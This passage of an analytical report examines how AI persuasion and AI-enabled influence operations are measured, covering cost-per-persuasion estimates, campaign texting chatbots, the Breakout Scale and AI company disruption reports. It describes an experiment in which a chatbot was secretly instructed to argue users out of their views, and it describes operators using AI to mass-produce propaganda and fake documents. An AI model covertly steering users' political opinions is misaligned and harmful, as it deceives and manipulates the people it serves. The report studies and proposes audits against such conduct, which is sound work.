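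Google DeepMind still treats manipulation as a separate risk. Its October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes another assessment against the critical level and a section on testing by outside groups. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses. But the companies largely assess their own models. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

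OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework of 2023 tracked persuasion as its own category and set risk levels by comparing models with human persuaders. A model whose writing was about as persuasive as a typical person's would rate as a medium risk, whether or not its methods were honest. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

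OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under this approach, no experimental result on persuasion, however large, crosses a capability threshold that could delay a release. OpenAI instead looks for breaches of its rules, such as a customer running an influence operation, and can act against them without proving that the operation changed anyone's mind. But investigators can find misuse only after it has begun, so investigations can't replace testing before release.

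The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists four risks that developers must assess: harmful manipulation, cyber attacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A sample safety framework by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the same four.

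The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It can involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This definition is broader than that of El-Sayed and colleagues, who would not count persuasion with sound reasons as manipulation. The code leaves developers to define measurable levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, so the same evidence might show an unacceptable risk under one company's levels but not under another's.

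The AI Act itself sets a stricter test. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if those techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

A transcript full of false urgency could help to prove the use of a manipulative technique, and a controlled experiment could show that the technique changed people's decisions, but neither would establish harm. If the Google DeepMind experiment had used a real supplement, for example, a regulator would still need evidence that buying it was likely to cause people significant harm.

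## Accounting for exposure outside the experiment

When a chatbot changes minds in an experiment, whether by honest or manipulative means, the researchers have supplied its audience by paying people to read a message to the end or to keep talking. A campaign's audience can delete the text, skip the video or close the browser tab, and most people do. Experiments therefore leave out the hardest step for a campaign, which is getting and holding people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues noted in their large British study in *Science* that it was unclear how far people would keep up demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

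### The price of a conversation

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of that step. They first ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people to measure how persuasive a chatbot is once someone is talking to it. In the first, participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the policy, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards and by about 5 points five weeks later.

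Campaigns rarely get three minutes of anyone's time, so the second experiment used real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and added two issues, the minimum wage and transgender people's use of restrooms. The chatbot and the advertisements persuaded nearly the same share of people. On a five-point scale, the advertisements did better by 0.059 points.

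Next, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, counting everyone who typed at least one message. Computing added about 5 cents per conversation.

cost per conversation = $199.74 ÷ 55 + $0.05 ≈ $3.68

cost per person persuaded = $3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

The 0.05 in the second line is the 5-point effect after five weeks, so 20 conversations produce one extra supporter. Offering $1 for a conversation in the advertisement lowered the cost per person persuaded to $53, and recruiting paid participants through the survey platform Prolific lowered it to $48.

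For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading people with YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. Political practitioners put the price at about $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents per view. But a viewer at home may look at their phone until the advertisement ends, whereas participants in the experiment were told to pay careful attention. The researchers therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the laboratory effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

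Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, which reduces the 5-point effect to 0.05 of a percentage point, or one extra supporter for every 2,000 views. At 5 cents a view, persuading one person costs $100.

### The assumption that decides the comparison

On these figures, chatbots look somewhat cheaper than advertisements. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) repeats the comparison with almost the same numbers, $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for advertisements. However, the calculation reduces the advertisement's effect to a hundredth of its laboratory size and does not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that they may be overstating what the chatbot can do. Here is the same calculation for the unpaid Meta conversations under other assumptions.

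| Share of the laboratory effect that survives | Advertisement, per person persuaded | Chatbot, per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement 1%, chatbot 100% (as published) | $100 | $74 |
| Advertisement 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $74 |
| Both 100% | $1 | $74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $526 |
| Both 1% | $100 | $7,360 |

Whenever the two shares are equal, the chatbot costs about 74 times as much for the same effect, however large the cut, because a conversation costs 74 times as much as a view and the two were about equally persuasive in the laboratory.

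Even if the chatbot keeps its whole effect, the advertisement is cheaper if it keeps more than about 1.4% of its effect (0.05 ÷ 3.68). Compared with the $48 conversations on Prolific, the threshold is about 2.1%. The experts' median answer is well above both. The published ranking therefore depends on assuming that the advertisement keeps 1% of its effect rather than, say, 3%, and nobody measured that share.

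Applying the same cut to both isn't obviously right either. The researchers asked the experts only about YouTube advertisements. Someone who clicks an invitation and starts typing is surely paying more attention than someone waiting for a music video, so more of the chatbot's effect may survive. But one typed message counted as a conversation on Meta, while participants in the experiments typically took four turns. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, they also found the Prolific participants more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came from Meta.

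A more persuasive model wouldn't by itself make chatbot conversations as cost-effective as advertising. To match an advertisement that costs $7 per person persuaded, a $3.68 conversation would need a lasting effect of about 52 percentage points, far more than the newer chatbots tested by Chen, Kalla and Le achieved even immediately after a conversation. Reducing the cost of exposure could help more, and the calculation shows how large the reduction would have to be.

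The same assumption affects how many people each method could persuade. Chen and colleagues estimate that a month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million viewers and gain 21,000 votes, while showing the $1 offer to 130 million adults on Meta would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. If both methods keep 14% of their laboratory effects, YouTube would gain about 294,000 votes and Meta about 8,000.

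There are also good reasons to think 14% is too high for advertisements. Broockman and colleagues found that experts predict persuasion badly. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on American campaigns, in which researchers randomly choose which real voters a campaign contacts. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. Some campaigns persuaded people when they contacted them long before election day, but those effects faded. Voters may be easier to move on a policy such as college tuition, where they have no party label to guide them.

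The 2018 finding applies both to chatbots and to the ordinary campaigning they compete with. If that campaigning changes hardly any votes in a general election, AI could beat it and still have very little effect. For the same reason, a chatbot that matches an advertisement in a survey experiment hasn't been shown to move an election.

### Chatbots that text voters

During the 2026 midterm elections, some American campaigns tried to start conversations by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, Ace Parsi, who was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters anyway. According to Deseret News (2026), the firm Convos sends mass texts for campaigns and answers the replies with models trained entirely on a candidate's website, past remarks or talking points. The opening text usually comes from a person,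 and the AI takes over if the voter replies, a Republican strategist explains in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign whose chatbot got an answer from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Of those who answered, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. In Wisconsin, the group Defend Our Courts used a Convos assistant to support Chris Taylor's campaign for the state supreme court. The group texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 (about 1%) responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

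Firms that sell the service sometimes quote higher rates. A partner at Vector Political told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond. The partner also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both figures can be right if the firm texts each person several times, so comparing reply rates requires knowing whether the denominator counts people or messages.

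Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7% reply, and the conversations have the same lasting 5-point effect as in the survey experiments. The campaign would have 17,000 conversations and gain 850 supporters. If the arguments affect only the 15% or so who talk at length, it would gain about 130. Both figures may be too high, since some people who answer a candidate's text already plan to vote for the candidate, and others reply only to insult the bot.

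The method can still work with a low reply rate because texts are cheap. If each text costs 3 cents (an invented figure), a 1.7% reply rate means about $1.80 per conversation, including computing, which is roughly half what Chen and colleagues paid on Meta. The campaign also learns what the voters who reply care about and can use that information elsewhere.

A reply rate doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The campaigns' figures have no control group and leave out the 98% or 99% of recipients who didn't answer. Some of those people may now think less of the candidate. NPR interviewed a woman in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day and feels "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting had worked until campaigns overused it. If AI makes it easier for every campaign to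 hold conversations by text, voters may ignore even more of the texts.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay to reach people, because its users already come to the chatbot every day, trust it with their tax questions and read its answers. The company could instruct the chatbot to slip political arguments into ordinary conversations, and the cost calculation for campaigns would no longer apply.

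*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tests this directly. The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, image generation and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could import settings from their usual chatbot. For four weeks, the researchers paid them to do weekly tasks, such as planning a trip, to get them used to the service. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

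In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups:

- **Covert persuasion:** For eight weeks, the chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's existing view on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject only where it came up naturally, and at most once in a relevant conversation.
- **One overt conversation:** Participants used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had a single conversation during the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.
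- **Control:** Participants used the ordinary chatbot throughout.

The researchers chose a basic income as the topic because few Americans hold firm opinions about it and because a chatbot can bring it up in conversations about everyday subjects such as jobs and money. Everyone was paid for having at least ten conversations a week, on whatever subjects they liked.

Covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069). The one overt conversation moved them by 0.36 (interval from 0.31 to 0.41). On a yes-or-no version of the question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (interval from −1.6 to 3.7), and the overt conversation shifted them by 21.

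The researchers call the covert effect statistically significant. They had planned a one-sided test, which checks only for opinion change in the intended direction, and the result would have been only borderline significant in a two-sided test. The interval is more informative because it rules out an effect even a quarter as large as that of the overt conversation.

### Why so little of the effect survived

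Most conversations gave the chatbot no occasion to mention a basic income, and it did so in about 3.4% of conversations in the covert group. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end of the eight weeks, 60% had seen at least one mention, while the other 40% had never encountered the chatbot's hidden bias.

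The effect was weak only partly because some people didn't receive the message. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who received an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions had no effect on anyone who never received such an argument, the effect on people who received one because of their assignment is the overall effect divided by 0.51.

| Who the estimate describes | Effect (standard deviations) |
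|---|---|
| Everyone in the covert group | 0.034 |
| People who received a covert argument because of their assignment | 0.068 |
| The same, if an opening arose in the day before the final survey | 0.14 |
| People assigned to one overt conversation | 0.36 |

The overt conversation was about ten times as effective as covert persuasion across the whole group, and about five times as effective when the covert effect is measured only among people the covert persuasion reached. The covert effect may have faded before the survey, which would explain part of the remaining gap. Its estimate doubles for people who had an opening within a day of the survey, but that comparison is only suggestive because who had a recent opening depended on the participants' own behaviour.

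The arguments were also much shorter. The sentences that named a basic income typically totaled 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. A user who asks for help with a household budget may skip over a remark about government payments. Repetition didn't make up for this. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions didn't change any more. The weekly surveys didn't show an effect growing over time either.

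Secretly instructing a chatbot to persuade people can change their opinions if someone else gets them to discuss the subject. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid participants to talk with the chatbot about social media and, for some of them, secretly told it to take a favourable view. Opinions of social media became more positive by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later.

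Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers argue that a company would suffer commercially if its chatbot pushed harder. This is plausible, but the users' behaviour supports it less than their answers do. They sent about as many messages as the control group during the eight weeks, perhaps because the payments encouraged them to, and trusted the chatbot about as much.

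Some features of the study probably made covert persuasion look stronger than it would be in practice. The issue was easy, the payments led people to have more conversations than they otherwise would have, and the researchers changed the service to create openings. Other features probably made it look weaker. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and did not train the models to be persuasive, and participants had used the service for only a month and knew they were in a study. The chatbot also always argued against the user's view. Getting existing supporters to vote or sign something is a different task, and the petition experiments suggest that AI may be better at it.

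The researchers note that an effect of 0.034 standard deviations could still matter in a close election. A company with tens of millions of voters among its users would pay almost nothing to reach each one.

### The dispute over missing effects

Tadepalli looked for AI's influence on politics and found almost none, though it should be visible by now if AI beats champion debaters in experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had changed minds, there should have been a late swing to Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, Republicans lost heavily, and the polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments study persuasion under the easiest conditions, with volunteers who treat the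 AI as a trusted source.

The poll argument is weak because an election result combines the effects of everything that influenced the vote. Suppose Republicans gained 1 point from the advertisements but lost 5 from a late rise in Democratic turnout. Democrats would then do 4 points better than the polls predicted, as they did. The result would be the same if the advertisements had no effect and Republicans lost 4 points from turnout. Also, voters persuaded by the advertisements in September would have told pollsters in October that they planned to vote Republican, so they would not appear as a late swing.

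AI-generated advertisements are also a poor test of the experiments' findings, because the largest laboratory effects come from conversations in which the model can answer objections, which an advertisement can't do. The campaign chatbots are a much closer test. Their low reply rates support Tadepalli's view that AI has trouble getting people to listen, but don't measure its effect on those who do.

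The midterms count against the most dramatic predictions. If only one party had used AI, and it had shifted opinion across the electorate by close to the 10 points or more that conversations produce in experiments, the swing would have been hard to miss. But a 1-point effect would not be visible in the vote totals.

Linch reaches a similar conclusion with more hesitation. Linch's best guess is that current AI is between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion, although the experiments suggest it is at or above the professional level. Linch gives more weight to the impression that AI has little influence in the world than to the experimental evidence, which Linch considers limited.

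Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasive ability. Linch's definition includes capturing attention, building relationships and persuading a mass audience, so a system that nobody listens to scores badly. Hackenburg and colleagues measured only how much a persuader influences someone already in the conversation. AI can be better than professionals on this narrower measure and worse on the broader one. The narrower measure is more useful for judging whether a model could win over a jury, and the broader one for judging the risk of a mass campaign.

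Simon describes persuading people as the "easy" part and getting their attention as difficult. Simon expects such bottlenecks to limit AI's persuasive power for the foreseeable future, whether its purpose is good or bad. A health service with an excellent chatbot for smokers would still have to get them to open it, just as a propagandist would have to get people's attention.

A serious reply to all three writers is that people increasingly bring their political questions to chatbots themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who was torn over the Los Angeles mayoral primary and wanted to stop one candidate, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the council member Nithya Raman. Nobody had to pay for her attention. She had asked the question and was undecided, so she was the sort of voter a campaign would most like to reach.

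Such conversations seem to be rare so far. The eight-week study cites an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a recommendation on how to vote. But a small share of conversations can involve a large share of users. In the study, a basic income came up in 3.4% of conversations but reached 60% of participants over eight weeks. To judge exposure before an election, an evaluator needs to know how many people ask a chatbot about it in the months beforehand, which a weekly share of conversations doesn't show.

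The researchers offer another reason to expect modest effects. People who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. This reasoning probably holds for general debates about abortion or immigration, but it is less convincing when someone asks which of six unfamiliar candidates to choose for a local office, since even an engaged voter may have no opinion about them.

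Tests may also underestimate what models can do. Linch points out that researchers face practical and ethical limits on how hard they can push a model. Longer relationships might also make models more persuasive, because people may come to trust a familiar chatbot more than one they meet in a survey. The eight-week study is some evidence against a large gain of this kind. Covert persuasion seemed to work somewhat better on participants who trusted the service (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021 for the rest), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Four weeks is also short compared with the years some people will have used the same assistant.

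The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evaluations may overestimate or underestimate persuasive effects, and that "more research is needed to assess these effects under realistic conditions", though ethical concerns make such research difficult. It also says that the risk could grow sharply as developers train models to persuade and people come to depend on them, or could level off because of real-world complications. On the evidence available in 2026, levelling off fits campaigns that have to find their own audience. Much less is known about the possibility of sharp growth, because the one long field experiment used a restrained chatbot that participants had used for only a few weeks.

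### Measuring reach and effect together

A campaign could test whether its chatbot worked by randomly choosing which voters to text and later surveying everyone, including people who never replied. This would give the effect per person targeted, which is what matters for an election, but that effect is almost impossible to measure when few people reply. If 1.7% reply and the effect on them is 5 points, the average effect is 0.085 of a percentage point. By the usual rule for yes-or-no questions, detecting it would take about 5.5 million people in each group.

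Field researchers have a more efficient method. The campaign texts everyone the same opening message and randomises only the people who reply. Half talk with the persuasive chatbot and half with one that discusses something harmless. Because everyone in the comparison answered the text, the 98% who ignored it no longer dilute the result. Detecting a 5-point effect takes about 1,600 people per group, or 3,200 replies, which a campaign could get by texting around 190,000 voters. If only one in ten of those who reply also answers the survey, the campaign would need to text 1.9 million, still far fewer than with the other method.

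Multiplying the effect measured among people who answered a real campaign text by the reply rate then gives an estimate for everyone the campaign texted. This estimate misses any effect of the opening message on people who read it and didn't reply, so the campaign should also leave some voters untexted and compare the two groups to see whether the texts made people dislike the candidate. Even irritation large enough to cancel out the gain would be hard to detect, because it would average less than a tenth of a percentage point across everyone who ignored the text.

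Outsiders can measure exposure to persuasion from a company's own chatbot without access to its users. Covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's replies, so an auditor can send the same few thousand everyday questions every month and count how often a political argument appears and which side it favours. An instruction like the one in the eight-week study would increase mentions of a basic income in answers about budgets and job losses. The audit would not measure whether users changed their minds, but it would measure the exposure rate that survey experiments leave out. If a company tried to push users' politics in a general direction instead of on one issue, its chatbot's answers would change on many subjects, giving auditors more chances to notice.

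## Judging a real influence operation

Nobody randomly assigns people to a covert influence operation. By the time an investigator finds one, it has usually been running for a while, its audience has read many other things, and its operators won't explain what they wanted. The investigator works from articles, accounts, view counts and perhaps a news story that repeated the operators' claims. Most of this evidence shows how much the operators did or how far their material spread, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

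### What an investigator can observe

DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that questions remain about whether these campaigns influence public opinion. An investigator can use the three words of the title as a checklist, asking what an operation produced, whether it persuaded anyone, and whether it gained its sponsor any power, such as a change of policy. An operation can produce a great deal and persuade nobody. It can also gain power without persuading the public, for example if a minister acts on a forged document that few other people see.

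Much of the available evidence concerns spread, which comes between production and persuasion.

| Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles or posts | The operation can produce this much | Whether anyone read them |
| Number of accounts or websites | The operator has invested in distribution | Whether they have real followers |
| Views | The material may have been on people's screens | Whether people read it, and how many views were fake |
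| Likes, replies and shares by real people | Some people noticed it and reacted | Whether they already agreed |
| Pickup by news media or politicians | A new audience met the claim | Whether that audience believed it |
| Change in opinion, compared with similar people who didn't see the material | The operation may have persuaded people | Whether the two groups differed in some other way |

View counts cause the most confusion because they can be enormous. After the 2016 American election, news outlets reported that as many as 126 million Facebook users could have seen content from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, accepts that this figure proves the operation was big but not that it measures the impact. The figure covers only Facebook and doesn't show how often each person saw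 the content. Adding figures from other platforms can mislead too. The agency posted over 9 million tweets, but more of them were in Russian than in English.

Investigators also rarely know what would count as success. In May 2016 the agency secretly organised two opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and the invitation to one encouraged people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters turned up, and nobody was hurt. When the story came out the following year, Nimmo and others assumed that the operation had worked. The turnout may have been enough if the agency wanted a photograph of Americans shouting at each other, but the operation failed if the aim was violence.

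### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo designed the Breakout Scale to compare operations using evidence that investigators can collect while an operation is still running. Investigators first find the community where the operators planted their message, then look for breakouts, moments when the message spreads to a new community. An operation's category rises as its message spreads further.

| Category | How far the message has spread | One of Nimmo's examples |
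|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and fell to zero within hours |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without a breakout | A pro-Chinese network with hundreds of accounts on three platforms, where all the reactions came from its own members |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
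| 4 | Mainstream media | A false story about the World Cup in Qatar that Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians | An actor who shared a false claim about 5G and COVID-19 |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The theft and release of Democratic Party emails in 2016, which led the party's chair to resign |

An operation's category can change over time. The Internet Research Agency had little success in spreading its messages in 2014, reached Category Six in 2016, and by late 2019 was back on a single platform with limited breakout. Nimmo considers Category Three the moment to act, because a story spreading on several platforms will probably soon attract journalists.

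Two investigators using the scale can check the same posts and news stories and agree on a category, which is harder with a claim like "this reached millions". The scale also helps a small team decide which of ten operations to deal with first.

### What the scale leaves out

The scale's biggest omission is belief, which Nimmo openly acknowledges. He thinks researchers can't practically measure changes in sentiment during a live operation, so the categories describe potential impact. A politician might repeat a false claim in a debate and lose the argument. A newspaper might quote a fake account only to mock it, and that still counts as a breakout. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) describes the scale as a way to measure impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. "Impact" in this sense means how far the content spread, not whether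 it persuaded anyone.

The categories also rank operations by the kind of audience they reached, regardless of its size. A false story in a small-town newspaper is Category Four, while one that a million people read in a single Facebook community is Category One. An operation can reach Category Six just by calling for violence, even if nobody listens. Nimmo puts the Houston rallies there despite their poor turnout, because someone who had discovered the plan beforehand would have needed to treat it as urgent. That reasoning makes more sense for an alarm than for a measure of results.

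*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) raises another problem, which is that the scale suits operations that try to go viral, while some operators would rather join a community and build relationships with its members. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, made the same point in 2025 after finding a firm that ran fake political personas for clients. This gap matters because conversations are much more persuasive than posts in some experiments. An operation that befriended 30 journalists and slowly changed their views might never get past Category One.

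### Reading the AI companies' reports

AI companies now publish regular reports on the influence operations they find among their users. OpenAI's first, in 2024, covered five operations. None got above Category Two or had much interaction with real people, according to The Decoder. Some of the operators had used AI to write replies to their own posts, so a simple count of replies would have overstated public interest. Earlier, an analyst at the security firm Recorded Future had told CyberScoop that posts sharing articles from a Russian operation called Doppelganger, some of them probably written by AI, got "a handful or so of views" at most.

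The most detailed recent report is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Five of its cases show the difference between figures on how much an operation produced and evidence about its audience.

| Operation | Production | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | No spread found beyond fake accounts and local influencers | 1 |
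| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Little observable engagement | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts | Millions of views and likes by the operator's own count, which nobody has verified | 2 |
| Fake news videos in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Videos on several channels, no evidence of a wider audience | 3 |
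| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Daily material for broadcast | On air every day, and carried by local news outlets | 4 |

The production column is precise because Anthropic can count what people ask Claude to write. Anthropic says its visibility into the content "ends once it's live", so it then depends on public reporting and other companies' data, as any outside investigator would, and the audience column is vague as a result.

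Producing more content didn't bring a larger audience. The French agency had thousands of articles and hardly any readers, while the radio station had listeners before it used Claude. Anthropic found that content reached the most real people when state media distributed it. This fits the evidence that getting attention is the hard part, and it suggests that an investigator should look at who owns the channel before counting the articles.

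The category assigned to an operation needs checking. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because its videos appeared on several platforms, but found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. Under Nimmo's definitions, an operation that appears on several platforms without a breakout belongs in Category Two. In the radio case, an investigation had found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station, so a broadcast there is closer to planting a message than to a breakout. Other local outlets carried the material, which is a stronger reason for the Category Four rating.

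Anthropic also writes that the Kenyan posts failed "to reach or influence any real people", which is more than the evidence shows. People who read a post without reacting leave no public trace, so an investigator who finds no spread can say only that they found none. In its summary of trends, Anthropic describes ghost-written testimony from another case as "delivered" at the UN Human Rights Council. The detailed account of that case is safer to quote, because there Anthropic says it can't confirm that the testimonies reached their intended audience.

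### OpenAI's first Category Five

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. OpenAI rated the Russian one Category Five, the first it has disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). This looks like a sharp rise from the Category Two of 2024, and it could be read as evidence that AI propaganda has become far more effective.

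The operators' use of ChatGPT makes that conclusion doubtful. They ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content, though they did use it to make fake leaked documents. But Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. The category applies to the whole operation, including those employees, and is not a score for AI text.

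Internal reports can reveal what the operators were trying to do, which investigators otherwise have to guess. But operators have an obvious reason to exaggerate their success when they report to their bosses. If they say that a newspaper ran their story, an investigator should confirm it by finding the published article.

The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under invented bylines. These are better evidence of influence than 100 articles on the operation's own website, since somebody else had to publish them, but their publication doesn't show how many people read them.

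OpenAI's definition of influence operations doesn't require success either. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines them as "deceptive attempts" to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes, so a company can correctly identify an influence operation that has influenced nobody. OpenAI has continued to give low ratings alongside the Category Five. It placed an operation that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data in Category One, and found that most of the operation's posts got little or no engagement.

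These reports are good evidence about what operators try to do with AI, but much weaker evidence about how often it works. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases, not typical ones. It also stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low reach partly reflects the bans. Operators who avoid detection don't appear in the reports at all, and they may be more skilful. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that operators sometimes use different companies' models for different tasks, so a company may see only part of an operation it catches.

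### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

Most influence operations are already using AI when they are discovered, so researchers have no pre-AI baseline for comparison. DC Weekly, a Russian-backed site that posed as an American news outlet, is an exception. It switched to AI on about 20 September 2023, and researchers could still collect nearly everything it had published. Morgan Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 of its articles in *Generative propaganda*.

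Before the switch, the site copied articles almost word for word from other outlets, mainly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Afterwards, it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media to fit the slant the site wanted. Wack and colleagues could date the change because the copied text disappeared and some articles included stray notes from the model, one of which mentioned GPT-3.

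Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. The articles also covered a wider range of subjects, and their average score on a statistical measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45. More of them mentioned guns and crime, even after allowing for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

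To test whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 880 Americans. They randomly chose ten articles about the invasion of Ukraine from each period. Participants read an article, said how much they agreed with its main claim, and rated the website's credibility.

Reading articles from either period substantially raised agreement compared with not reading them. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference wasn't significant. The website's credibility ratings also changed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the AI articles seem to have been about as good as the copied ones, although a survey of this size could miss a small difference.

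This is strong evidence that an operation can publish much more with AI without an obvious loss of quality. It is reasonable to infer that using AI was also cheaper, but Wack and colleagues couldn't see the site's costs, and they accept that other things may have changed at the same time. For example, the site might have hired someone that week.

The study doesn't show that AI helped the site change American opinion. The survey participants read the articles because researchers gave them out, and nobody knows how many people would have read them otherwise. More articles don't automatically bring more readers either. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site gets 10,000 visits a day, each to one article. With 100 articles, each gets 100 readers. With 240 articles of the same quality, each gets about 42, and the site persuades as many people as before. The additional articles help only if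 they attract new visitors, or make the site look enough like a real newspaper that people trust the few stories the operators care about. Wack and colleagues think the second is likely. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one of the site's invented stories, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. That would be Category Five, but it is evidence about the spread of one false story, and the 2.4-fold increase was in the routine articles around it.

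Investigators can learn a lot from text alone about how an operation's articles were produced. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, examined 2,646 French articles from 84 fake news sites in the same Russian campaign as DC Weekly, and found pieces of the operators' instructions on 50 of them. One article contained a whole checklist, including instructions to condemn President Macron and speak well of Putin. The articles were also vaguer and more negative than ordinary French journalism and quoted fewer people. Icard and colleagues call such features "persuasion techniques", a term that describes how the articles were written and would apply even if nobody had read them.

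### Looking for an effect on opinions and votes

To look for an effect on real audiences, a researcher has to know who saw the operation's posts and how their opinions changed. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) collected data on both for the 2016 American election in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the vote, learned afterwards how they had voted, and checked which posts from Russian accounts had appeared in their feeds.

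Eady and colleagues estimate that about 32 million Americans had at least one such post in their feed over eight months. They also found that exposure was highly concentrated, with 1% of users accounting for 70% of exposures and 10% accounting for 98%.

| Users in the study | Share of Russian posts | Posts per person over eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (about 15 people) | 70% | About 32,000 |
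| Next 9% (about 135 people) | 28% | About 1,400 |
| Other 90% (about 1,346 people) | 2% | About 10 |

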